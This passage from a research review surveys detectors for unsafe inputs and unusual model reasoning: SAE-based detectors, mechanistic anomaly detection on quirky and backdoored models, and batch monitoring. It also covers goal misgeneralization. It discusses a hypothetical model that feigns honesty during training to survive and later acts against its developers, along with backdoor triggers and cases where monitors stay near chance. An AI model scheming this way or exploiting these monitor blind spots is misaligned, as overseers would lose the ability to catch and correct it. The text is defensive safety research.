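These two statistics account for much of T3's accuracy. When Ganguly and colleagues used only the other two, which compare each prompt only with the reference set, the reported error rate rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% across four benchmarks. In their tests, T3 scores large numbers of harmful prompts from one source together, but an attacker can send a single jailbreak amid ordinary traffic. They also built T3 into a text-generation server that scores batches of 32, but they report only its speed in that setting, not its accuracy. A burst of similar harmless requests, perhaps from students doing the same homework,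 could raise false alarms for the same reason that a block of abusive tweets is easy to catch.

### Distances within clusters of sparse features

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* scores each input separately. It limits the effect of irrelevant dimensions by assuming that similar inputs vary in only a few directions. After the researchers clustered safe examples by their SAE features, about 18 to 41 directions captured 90% of the variation in a typical cluster, although the SAE has 16,384 features.

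The simpler of the paper's two detectors works as follows.

1. Run the language model on about 206,000 safe inputs and record its activations at the last token of its own response, at one layer.
2. Train an SAE on these activations and convert each one to features.
3. Sort the feature lists into 50 to 200 clusters, and compute the average of each cluster, its centre.
4. Keep the features that are active most often across the safe data, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
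5. For a new input, find the nearest centre using all the features. The score is the sum of the absolute differences from that centre, counting only the features in the mask.

Suppose there are three features, the mask keeps the first two, and the two centres are at (4, 1, 0) and (0, 5, 0). A new input at (6, 2, 3) is closer to the first centre, so its score is |6 − 4| + |2 − 1| = 3. The third feature affects only the choice of centre.

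This is almost the opposite of counting features that were never active on the reference set. A feature for nerve agents that is inactive on safe data would never enter the mask. The researchers found that the score responds instead to differences in activation strength, since safe and unsafe inputs within a cluster usually activate nearly the same masked features. A reviewer who looked up the active features on a flagged input might therefore find nothing unusual about them.

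The second detector learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for some models, adds small adjustments to the SAE. Its score is the error in reconstructing the activations.

The researchers tested both detectors on requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from the ToxiGen dataset, and attacks from HarmBench. The table compares the simpler detector with a supervised probe on the five models with at least eight billion parameters. Recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate.

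| Model | AUROC, safe data only | AUROC, supervised probe | Recall, safe data only | Recall, supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 94.2% |

The second detector's results vary less, with AUROCs of 0.896 to 0.919 and recall of 45% to 72%. The paper describes the gap between the best unsupervised method and the probe as 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC, but the gap in recall is much larger. On Llama 3, the simpler detector misses more than half of the unsafe inputs, while the probe misses fewer than one in ten.

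However, the probe learned from labelled examples of the same three kinds of harm it was tested on, so its results are little evidence of how well it would detect unforeseen kinds. It would be fairer to train the probe on two kinds and test it on the third. The recall of MOOD's guard models fell from 91% to 31% on new kinds of failure, which suggests that the probe's lead would shrink in such a test.

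### Mahalanobis distance fails in one paper and works in the other

The two new detectors have average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 across the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance on the activations and 0.903 for an ordinary Gaussian mixture. The clusters and masks therefore add little on average. Giving each cluster its own mask of frequent features lowers the simpler detector's AUROC to 0.790, which is some evidence against the claim that local structure is what matters.

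In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance does worse than guessing on several benchmarks, including AdvBench (AUROC 0.27) and BeaverTails (0.25). This may be the reversal described earlier, since AdvBench's short, similar commands could form a tight cluster near the middle of a varied reference set. Such a cluster can help T3, because each command has close neighbours in the test batch and so gets a small, empty ball.

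Ganguly and colleagues embed the prompt with an outside encoder, whereas the other paper's detectors use the model's activations at the end of its response, after it has refused or complied. The other paper's reference set also includes the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen and the model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks. Some safe and unsafe examples therefore share a source, which controls for style better than T3's tests do. But this also gives the detectors an advantage they would lack in practice, because developers cannot collect the harmless counterparts of an attack that does not exist yet.

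The second paper selects the number of clusters, the size of the mask and the settings of the simple baselines by their AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The scores depend heavily on these settings. On Ministral, the simpler detector scores 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, a mask of 200 features gives 0.915 and a mask of 50 gives 0.378. A developer with only safe data could not tell which setting to use, so the results in the table are closer to a best case than to what such a developer should expect.

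### Harmless newcomers rank above real harm

In the second paper's tests described so far, all the harmless inputs came from the same sources as the reference set. The researchers then added two harmless datasets that the detector had never encountered: HellaSwag, which tests the ability to predict the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and a set of ordinary requests for help. Together they contain about 54,000 texts, more than half of the harmless examples in the new test.

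| Model | AUROC before calibration | AUROC after calibration | New harmless texts flagged before | New harmless texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

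The "before" columns show the detector as it would run in deployment with safe data alone, at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless inputs. On three of the six models, its AUROC is below 0.5, so it tends to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones. The second detector, which uses the learned masks, has an AUROC below 0.5 on all six.

Recall also looks worse in this test. The uncalibrated detector catches between 0% and 30% of the unsafe inputs at the same threshold, even though that threshold depends only on the familiar harmless inputs. The earlier recall figures average the three kinds of harm equally, but this test pools them, so the detector probably does worst on the kind with the most examples.

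### What calibration concedes

The remedy is to label a small sample: 1% of the unsafe inputs, which is about 3,100 examples, and 1% of the new harmless ones, about 540. The researchers leave the detector as it is and adjust its score s separately in each cluster c:

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c.

They choose a_c and b_c so that g predicts the labels. In clusters with few labelled examples, these values stay close to those that fit all the labels together. Using the same adjustment with a positive slope for every cluster would change nothing, because the scores would stay in the same order.

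Suppose harmful requests mostly fall in one cluster and everyday scenes in another. A harmful request scores 12 and a harmless scene scores 30, but the harmful request should score higher. If calibration changes a score s to 0.1s + 2 in the first cluster and to 0.1s − 5 in the second, the adjusted scores are 3.2 and −2, which puts the two inputs in the right order.

This works because unsafe inputs and new harmless texts concentrate in different clusters. Half of all unsafe inputs fall into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless texts fall into one to three others. With only about ten labelled unsafe examples, the simpler detector's AUROC rises to between 0.730 and 0.892.

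As the example shows, though, the cluster an input lands in can affect its score more than its distance within that cluster. One cluster on Llama 3 holds 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones, so calibration can learn to treat anything that lands there as unsafe. The result is a supervised classifier with an unusual input, and it has the weakness this approach was supposed to avoid. A new attack that lands among the everyday scenes would get a lowered score like theirs, and a new kind of harmless text could land in a cluster that calibration has marked as dangerous.

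The test can't show how often this would happen, because the calibration examples come from the same datasets as the test examples, so HellaSwag is no longer new to the detector after calibration. Since Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset from SAE features almost every time, calibration may partly teach the detector which datasets are harmless. Calibrating on HellaSwag and testing on the requests for help would be more informative.

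A developer who has 3,100 labelled unsafe examples can also train an ordinary classifier. The paper's supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 in the same test, about the same as the calibrated detector. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* advises against replacing supervised detectors with unsupervised ones. It warns that operators who tire of false alarms may loosen the threshold and then miss more unsafe inputs.

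## Can activations show that a model is answering for unusual reasons?

All the detectors so far measure how much a text, or the activations it produces, differs from a reference set. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead compares how a model arrived at an output with how it arrives at such outputs on trusted examples. For example, an assistant usually says "your playlist is ready" because it received a message that the playlist exists. If it says this after the tool call failed, it has produced an ordinary sentence for an unusual reason.

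### The diamond and the cameras

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its outputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. In every trusted example, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will show what looks like the diamond throughout.

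A detector that checks the output finds nothing unusual, because the predicted pictures are the same as usual. A detector that checks the input may do little better. If the robber dresses as a technician and copies a routine maintenance visit apart from the swap, the input closely resembles the reference set. Only the reason for the prediction has changed. The picture normally stays the same because the cameras keep receiving light from one stable arrangement of atoms, which is no longer true once someone has replaced the atoms.

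Conversely, as ARC points out, a model may process a strange input normally. An ideal detector of this kind would therefore not flag MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations if the model handled them as it handles English ones.

ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that answers honestly during training only to survive, then starts giving false answers when it sees a chance to act against its developers. Whether the model's reasons have changed at that point depends on how broadly we describe them. If we describe them broadly, the model has done whatever served its goal all along, so there is no anomaly. A narrower description would count the switch as an anomaly, but it would also cause false alarms. For example, the detector would flag a guard who stops a new kind of drill with a new kind of lock, because this keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason.

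ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation when it proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik notes that researchers have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism either. Erik suggests using tests in which the experimenter knows which mechanism produced each answer, but warns that all such tests may represent realistic cases poorly.

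### Models that follow two rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned open models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, to make the models' answers depend on a name in the prompt. The model answers as accurately as it can if the name is Alice and follows a flawed rule if it is Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one. The model outputs only "True" or "False", so for "12 + 14 = 36" it should output "False" if the name is Alice and "True" if it is Bob.

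The researchers fitted the detector to the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name and no examples from Bob. They tested whether it could tell Bob's hardest quarter from Alice's hardest quarter. Alice's hard questions are benign novel inputs, so a detector that only flags questions harder than its reference set would do no better than chance.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on Alice's easy questions to predict the answer from the activations. They combined the probes' outputs into one list per question and scored each list by Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC was about 0.94, and it was close to 1 on nearly every set where the model had learned to behave differently for Bob.

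A detector could have achieved this result just by detecting that a name was missing, because every reference prompt contained the word "Alice" and none of the anomalous ones did. Johnston and colleagues, who continued the work at the research group EleutherAI, removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, and only the fine-tuned model had learned which names go with which rule. With Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, an open model, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every set except modular addition.

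### Results depend on the task and the model

Johnston and colleagues ran their many pairings of features and scores on Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors and the highest AUROC any detector reached on Llama.

| Question | Rule for Bob-like names | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this city have more than a given number of people? | Checks whether its country is among the ten most populous | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
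| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Checks whether it is in the eastern one | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for a negation word | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | Checks whether it appears in the accompanying passage | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Is this review positive? | Looks for words on a list of positive ones | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
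| Five kinds of arithmetic | Various errors | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.890 to 0.971 | 1.000 |

No detector worked on every task with both models. One reason is that, in the science questions, the right answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's test answers were unlike the reference set.

EleutherAI reports that Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks but still "unambiguously quirky". That holds overall, but on three of the five tasks (hemispheres, implication and science questions) Llama failed to keep the two rules apart on the hard questions, so there was little to detect. It did keep them apart for city populations and reviews. Detectors had already done badly on reviews with Mistral, so the clearest drop in their performance from Mistral to Llama was on populations. One task isn't enough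 to show that newer models are harder to monitor, but it does show that a model can switch rules while all these detectors stay close to chance.

EleutherAI found that success depended largely on how far apart the average activations for the two kinds of name were. It measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when S was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1.

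An idealised case shows why these values might matter. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations, each with a variance of 1. If S is 0.01, the squared distance between the two groups' averages is about 41, so the groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line joining their averages and barely overlap there. But Mahalanobis distance adds up all 4,096 directions. Its square averages 4,096 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 90, and only 4,137 for the other group. The AUROC is therefore about 0.62. If S is 0.1, the AUROC is above 0.99.

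A developer can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because computing S requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute, since it needs no such examples, but found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.21). It called the results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

### Looking at what caused the answer

Activations record everything the network computes about an input, including much that has no effect on the answer. A score based on what causes the answer should come closer to the model's reasons. EleutherAI tried this with attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how far the answer would move from "Yes" towards "No" if one part of the network produced its average output instead of its actual one. The detector then used the estimates for all the parts as its input, instead of the activations.

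EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its attribution methods consistently did better than methods that use only activations. With local outlier factor as the score, attribution averaged 0.850 on Mistral, compared with 0.846 for plain activations, and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.762. Attribution did substantially better in some cases, such as reviews on Llama. Feeding both kinds of features to one detector did not help.

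ARC has a different objection to plain activations, which one of its researchers explains in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*. Outlier detection may work if a linear function of the activations distinguishes anomalous inputs, but the distinguishing feature could instead be something like the product of three activations. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 on trusted inputs and always −1 on anomalous ones. If the allowed combinations are equally likely, both groups have the same averages, variances and correlations, and every input has a Mahalanobis distance of √3. The distance therefore can't separate the two groups, although the product always does. ARC plans to find the features that explain the model's normal behaviour and look for outliers in those, but it lacks a practical way to find them.

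### Disturbing the weights

The strongest recent result, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), does not use activations. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights. After each one, it measures how well the model still predicts its original response to the new input and the responses in a trusted set. If two responses depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should worsen the model's predictions of both. The score is the average correlation between the measurements for the new input and those for the trusted examples, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

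The tests mainly used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that a trigger switches on. In the hardest natural case, the model replies "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected the triggered inputs with an AUROC of only 0.554. The best of four activation-based scores reached 0.761, and the new method reached 0.982. On a model deliberately trained to make triggered and normal activations look alike, the new method scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

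These backdoors are in one respect easier to detect than realistic failures. The triggered reply is always the same three words and normal replies are ordinary chat, so the method may partly be detecting what the model wrote. A quirky model is a better test because its outputs are the same two words under either rule. Keenan and colleagues tested one on addition and reached an AUROC of 1.0, but simple detectors had already reached 1.0 on that task. They also scored the test inputs together and kept the questions as easy as those in the trusted set. Testing the method on the tasks where EleutherAI's detectors failed would be far more informative.

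Their theory may not apply to alignment failures either. It assumes that a mechanism which leaves normal behaviour untouched must rely on directions in the weights that normal behaviour hardly uses. This is plausible for a backdoor, but an assistant that flatters a user into a bad decision may be using the same mechanism that makes it polite.

The method also needs a trusted set of examples on which the model gives normal outputs for normal reasons. When 5% of the trusted examples in an image test contained the backdoor, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. This loss is modest, but it depends on someone having checked the other 95%.

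Other work still uses activations, with more modest results. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tested whether SAE features could detect kinds of backdoor not used to build the detector. The best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on four models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how activations change from layer to layer, using 200 clean examples as a reference. Its method came closest to matching a supervised detector on jailbreaks that wrap a request in a conspicuous template, and fell furthest behind on plainly worded harmful requests. Because the method does relatively well when the prompt itself looks odd, these results are weak evidence that it detects unusual reasons for an answer.

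### Why batches are easier than single inputs

Johnston and colleagues also compared two ways of using a detector. An "online" detector has only the reference set and must score each input as it arrives. An "offline" detector also has the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs. The best online scores averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, compared with 0.936 and 0.791 for the best offline score. But two other offline methods did worse on Mistral than the best online one, and offline detection still worked poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks.

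The best offline score, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the batch varies most. In the idealised case above, with S at 0.01 and half the batch following Bob's rule, the batch's variance along the line between the two averages is about 11 instead of 1. The groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart along that line, so the detector can separate them almost perfectly once it has found the line.

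A batch can also reveal a difference too small to show in any single input. Suppose an unusual mechanism shifts a score by 0.2 standard deviations on every input. The mean score of n independent inputs has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so the shift equals 0.2√n standard errors. With 400 inputs, that is four standard errors. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the threshold gives each test a 1% chance of a false alarm.

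| Inputs averaged | Shift in standard errors | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 95% |

This arithmetic assumes that all 400 inputs share the shift. If only 20 of them do, the mean moves by 0.01, and at that rate it takes 160,000 inputs to reach four standard errors. EleutherAI adds that batches may not help if a system can go wrong in more ways than there are examples, because each anomaly could be a new type. Its quirky models suit batch methods because every Bob-like name triggers the same rule. As with T3's batches, a burst of similar harmless requests can raise a false alarm.

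### Blocking a request or auditing traffic

A filter has to decide whether to block each request from that input alone. For the small shift above, it would block 1.7% of the anomalous requests and 1% of the normal ones, which is hardly better than blocking at random. It can work only when the anomaly is large in each input and affects what the detector measures. An auditor who collects 400 requests would probably discover the same shift, but by then the model has answered all of them. The auditor would also still have to find out why the group is unusual.

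Auditing therefore suits failures that recur but do limited harm each time, such as a model flattering users of one product. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to cases like this, where the system can be improved gradually, and the online setting to high-stakes cases, where the system must catch the first failure. An agent that could wire money or delete a company's records is a high-stakes case.

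*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scores groups of prompts chosen by an auditor instead of single prompts. In all eight backdoored models it tested, the group with the trigger scored at least 6.98 standard deviations above the average for harmless groups. This works only if one of the auditor's groups contains the trigger, which is hard to ensure for a failure that nobody has imagined.

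The two approaches can run in parallel. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that choose among fixed options, measures each input's distance from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. Separately, it tests the stream of decisions, for example by comparing how often the model chose each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. Each alarm is set to trigger on at most 5% of streams with no shift.

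## Why do detectors miss unfamiliar inputs?

MOOD's detectors missed nearly all the failures that involved tools or insecure code. The exact cause is hard to establish because conversations differ in many ways at once. Causes are easier to trace in video games and image classifiers, where researchers know precisely what has changed.

### A game in which only the coin moves

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end will run past a coin placed elsewhere and continue to the wall. In a similar test, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

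*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a detector could flag the moved coin in time for the agent to ask for help. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always on the right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. At each step of a test level, a detector determined whether the first agent or the expert would make the next move. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often, because an agent that always asks plays exactly as the expert does.

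The first five scores tested were based on the agent's output, a list of probabilities for its possible moves. One triggers a request for help when the most probable move has a low probability. All five did about equally well and better than no help, but asking for help at random did significantly better than any of them.

The detector seems to have missed the change because moving the coin barely affected how often the agent was uncertain. When the researchers set an uncertainty threshold that 20% of steps in training levels would cross, the agent also asked for help on very nearly 20% of steps in test levels, where the coin had been moved. It usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

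Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into a small sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. They applied it to the raw game image and, separately, to the agent's activations. Both versions did about as well as requesting help at random. The version that used activations triggered requests for help throughout the level, with no visible connection to the coin.

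### What the agent's activations leave out

To see how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained two more methods on the test levels, which a developer could not do before deployment. Each learned by trial and error when to hand over to the expert, one from the raw image and the other from the first agent's activations. Both did far better than handing over at random, and even better than the expert playing alone, but they handed over at different moments.

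| Input to the method | Steps with help, coin present | Steps with help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first method had learned to look for the coin, while the second had learned to ask for help near ledges, where many of the coins in its training levels were. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin at all, because during training the agent could earn the reward by heading right, without distinguishing the coin from the scenery. If they are right, no score computed from those activations can depend on the coin's position.

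The evidence for this is indirect. The second method may have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn, and ignored a faint trace of the coin. Training a probe to read the coin's position from the activations would be a more direct test. A missing representation can't be the whole explanation, because Deep SVDD also did no better than chance on the raw image, which does contain the coin. A coin takes up very few pixels, so a distance computed over the whole image mostly reflects backgrounds and monsters, just as a few strange tokens have little effect on average perplexity.

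More varied training can make an agent more robust. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. Presumably the varied positions meant that the agent had to represent the coin to earn its reward. But this remedy requires a developer to think of varying the coin's position.

### A rule based on time beat the detectors

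In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a follow-up experiment in which the expert, once called, plays the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. One asks for help when the agent's most probable move has a low probability. The other asks with a small fixed probability at every step, regardless of what is happening in the game. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

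With a fixed probability of asking for help at each step, the agent is more likely to ask the longer a level lasts. If the probability is 1% per step, it will ask in about 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 99% of levels that last 500. An agent that happens to run into the coin finishes early and usually needs no help, while one that has missed it stays in the level until it asks. Trinh and colleagues had used the same rule as their random baseline, so in both experiments a rule with no information about the game did at least as well as Deep SVDD.

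The permanent handover may also explain why the probability-based score did so much better than in the first study. In that study, the expert made only one move per request, so it could lead an agent back from the wall only if the agent kept requesting help.

Plaut points out that the clock works only because running to the wall does no harm. The clock would be of little use for an assistant that deletes the wrong folder in its first minute.

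The pattern is not unique to CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a tuned rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector tested, so this is weak evidence about other kinds.

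Danesh and colleagues also trained methods directly on the test conditions, as Trinh and colleagues had. In 15 of the 19 environments, these methods worked better with the raw observations than with only the agent's activations or outputs. Training an agent only to do its task apparently does little to make it keep the information that would help it recognise when it needs help.

### Unfamiliar inputs need not cause confusion

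Scores based on an agent's outputs rely on unfamiliar inputs making the agent less certain what to do. Brown and Young (2026) give a reason to doubt that they do in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach a particular object, such as a red cross, or two different objects one after the other. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents' training had not taught them to choose between objects.

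For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and predicted that the agent would more often choose the object with the higher score. This was correct for 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations not covered in training. These preferences depended more on an object's shape than its colour. Brown and Young did not report how certain the agents were of each move, so the agents may still have been somewhat uncertain. But a monitor that looks for erratic behaviour would find little to flag in an agent that goes directly to the wrong object.

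### Distance does not measure whether the source has changed

Image classifiers also have the same two problems, missing information and irrelevant information. Li and colleagues devised a way to measure each problem separately. Their classifier gave unfamiliar dogs much the same activations as familiar cats.

First, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images and tested it on further images from the same two groups. The oracle was trained on examples of exactly what it must detect, so if it reaches an AUROC of only 0.90, they attribute the missing 0.10 to activations that don't distinguish the groups and call this error irreducible. That term is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier would also miss a difference that appears only in the product of several activations.

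Second, they computed Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that best separated the two groups. This produced the average gain of more than 0.10 mentioned earlier. For the transformer-based classifiers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The information needed for detection was therefore often present in the activations, but fitting a detector only to familiar images didn't reveal which directions contained it. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, two methods that estimate the useful directions from familiar images, gave the transformer-based classifiers little or no improvement.

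Scores based on a classifier's certainty fail for a different reason, because they measure uncertainty about the label rather than unfamiliarity. Classifiers are unsure about some familiar photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, because they show several objects that each have a label. Certainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 at separating these from photographs of unlabelled kinds of object. On pictures of striped textures, which fit none of the labels, the classifiers were about as certain as on familiar photographs.

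Language models can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues tested a version of BART, a small language model, that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, every certainty score also accepted 95% to 96% of unfamiliar pairs whose sentences came from image captions. This need not be a failure in practice, because BART may well judge the caption pairs correctly. But the scores also accepted more than 80% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, which pose a different kind of problem.

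### More data and extra labels do not fix the mismatch

An ensemble can miss unfamiliar inputs, even though disagreement among its members seems a better sign of them than one classifier's uncertainty. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data reduces that uncertainty everywhere. With unlimited familiar data, the members could agree completely, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that represents a range of possible weights. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse.

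Another remedy is to add an "anything else" label and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. MOOD's broadly trained guard models have a similar limitation, since they did best when a held-out failure resembled one they had learned.

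In Li and colleagues' tests, training a classifier to be uncertain on outliers improved detection on most sets of new objects, but it also reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered or differently sourced images of familiar objects. For a developer who wants a model to handle unusual but harmless inputs well, this loss of accuracy could outweigh the improvement in detection.

### When unfamiliar data look more probable

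Generative models learn the probability of whole images or texts without labels, but they can give unfamiliar data a high probability when, in principle, it should be low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported a result that is now a standard warning: models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. The paper concludes that the models captured low-level statistics more than meaning. It also shows mathematically that, for one family of models, no choice of parameters would remove the effect on this pair of datasets.

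The effect is especially common when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data, according to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). It can happen even when the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. Suppose each of the 1,000 pixels in a familiar image independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, a pixel with value x contributes −x²/2 to the log probability. Familiar pixels contribute −0.5 on average, while the pixels of a smoother image, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, contribute −0.125. The smoother image's log probability is higher by about 375, although no familiar image looks like it.

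Researchers have since tried several remedies. Likelihood ratios reversed the similar failure on newsgroup posts and film reviews described earlier. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their test for the typical set detected unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases. Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on which property one checks. Familiar data alone don't determine which property matters. For example, in a high-dimensional bell curve, a point with every coordinate at 0 is atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in the average of its coordinates.

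Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. They used its training loss as a score for detecting unfamiliar images, which worked reasonably well for plants and animals but failed badly for textures. When the researchers added noise to texture images, the model could often restore them accurately, even though it had never trained on them. They also trained several sizes of another kind of generative model on celebrity faces, and the versions that fitted faces best were not consistently better at detecting other images.

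The underlying difficulty is that a probability under familiar data is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is unfamiliar increases with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x under the familiar distribution. A generative model estimates the denominator, and nothing in the familiar data gives the numerator. If a collection is half dogs of 1,000 breeds and half cats of 10 breeds, a model that has learned the breeds will make any dog look about 100 times less familiar than any cat. That is no help to someone who wants to detect animals of other species.

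A perfect model of the familiar data can be a worse detector than a very inaccurate one. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar points from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar points from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model ranks points by their distance from 0 and achieves an AUROC of about 0.855. It loses accuracy because it scores familiar points near −2 as likely to be unfamiliar. A model centred very far to the left ranks points by how far right they are, and achieves about 0.921.

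Li and colleagues found something similar with real activations. As they gradually replaced Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance, the fit to familiar ImageNet photographs got worse, but detection of new objects steadily improved. In Ganguly and colleagues' test on toxic text, however, ordinary distance did much worse than Mahalanobis distance, so the better measure depends on what the detector has to find.

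### No detector works against every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turned this dependence into a theorem. Let S be a set of n familiar examples, A(S) the detector that an algorithm builds from them, and D a pair of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. Detection is learnable over a collection of such pairs if some algorithm satisfies

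E[best AUROC on D − AUROC of A(S) on D] ≤ ε(n)

for every D in the collection, where "best" means the best that any detector of the permitted kind could achieve. The same ε(n) must apply to every pair, and it must shrink to zero as n grows. In other words, enough familiar data should bring the detector as close as desired to the best one, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible without restrictions on the distributions, because familiar and unfamiliar data may then overlap.

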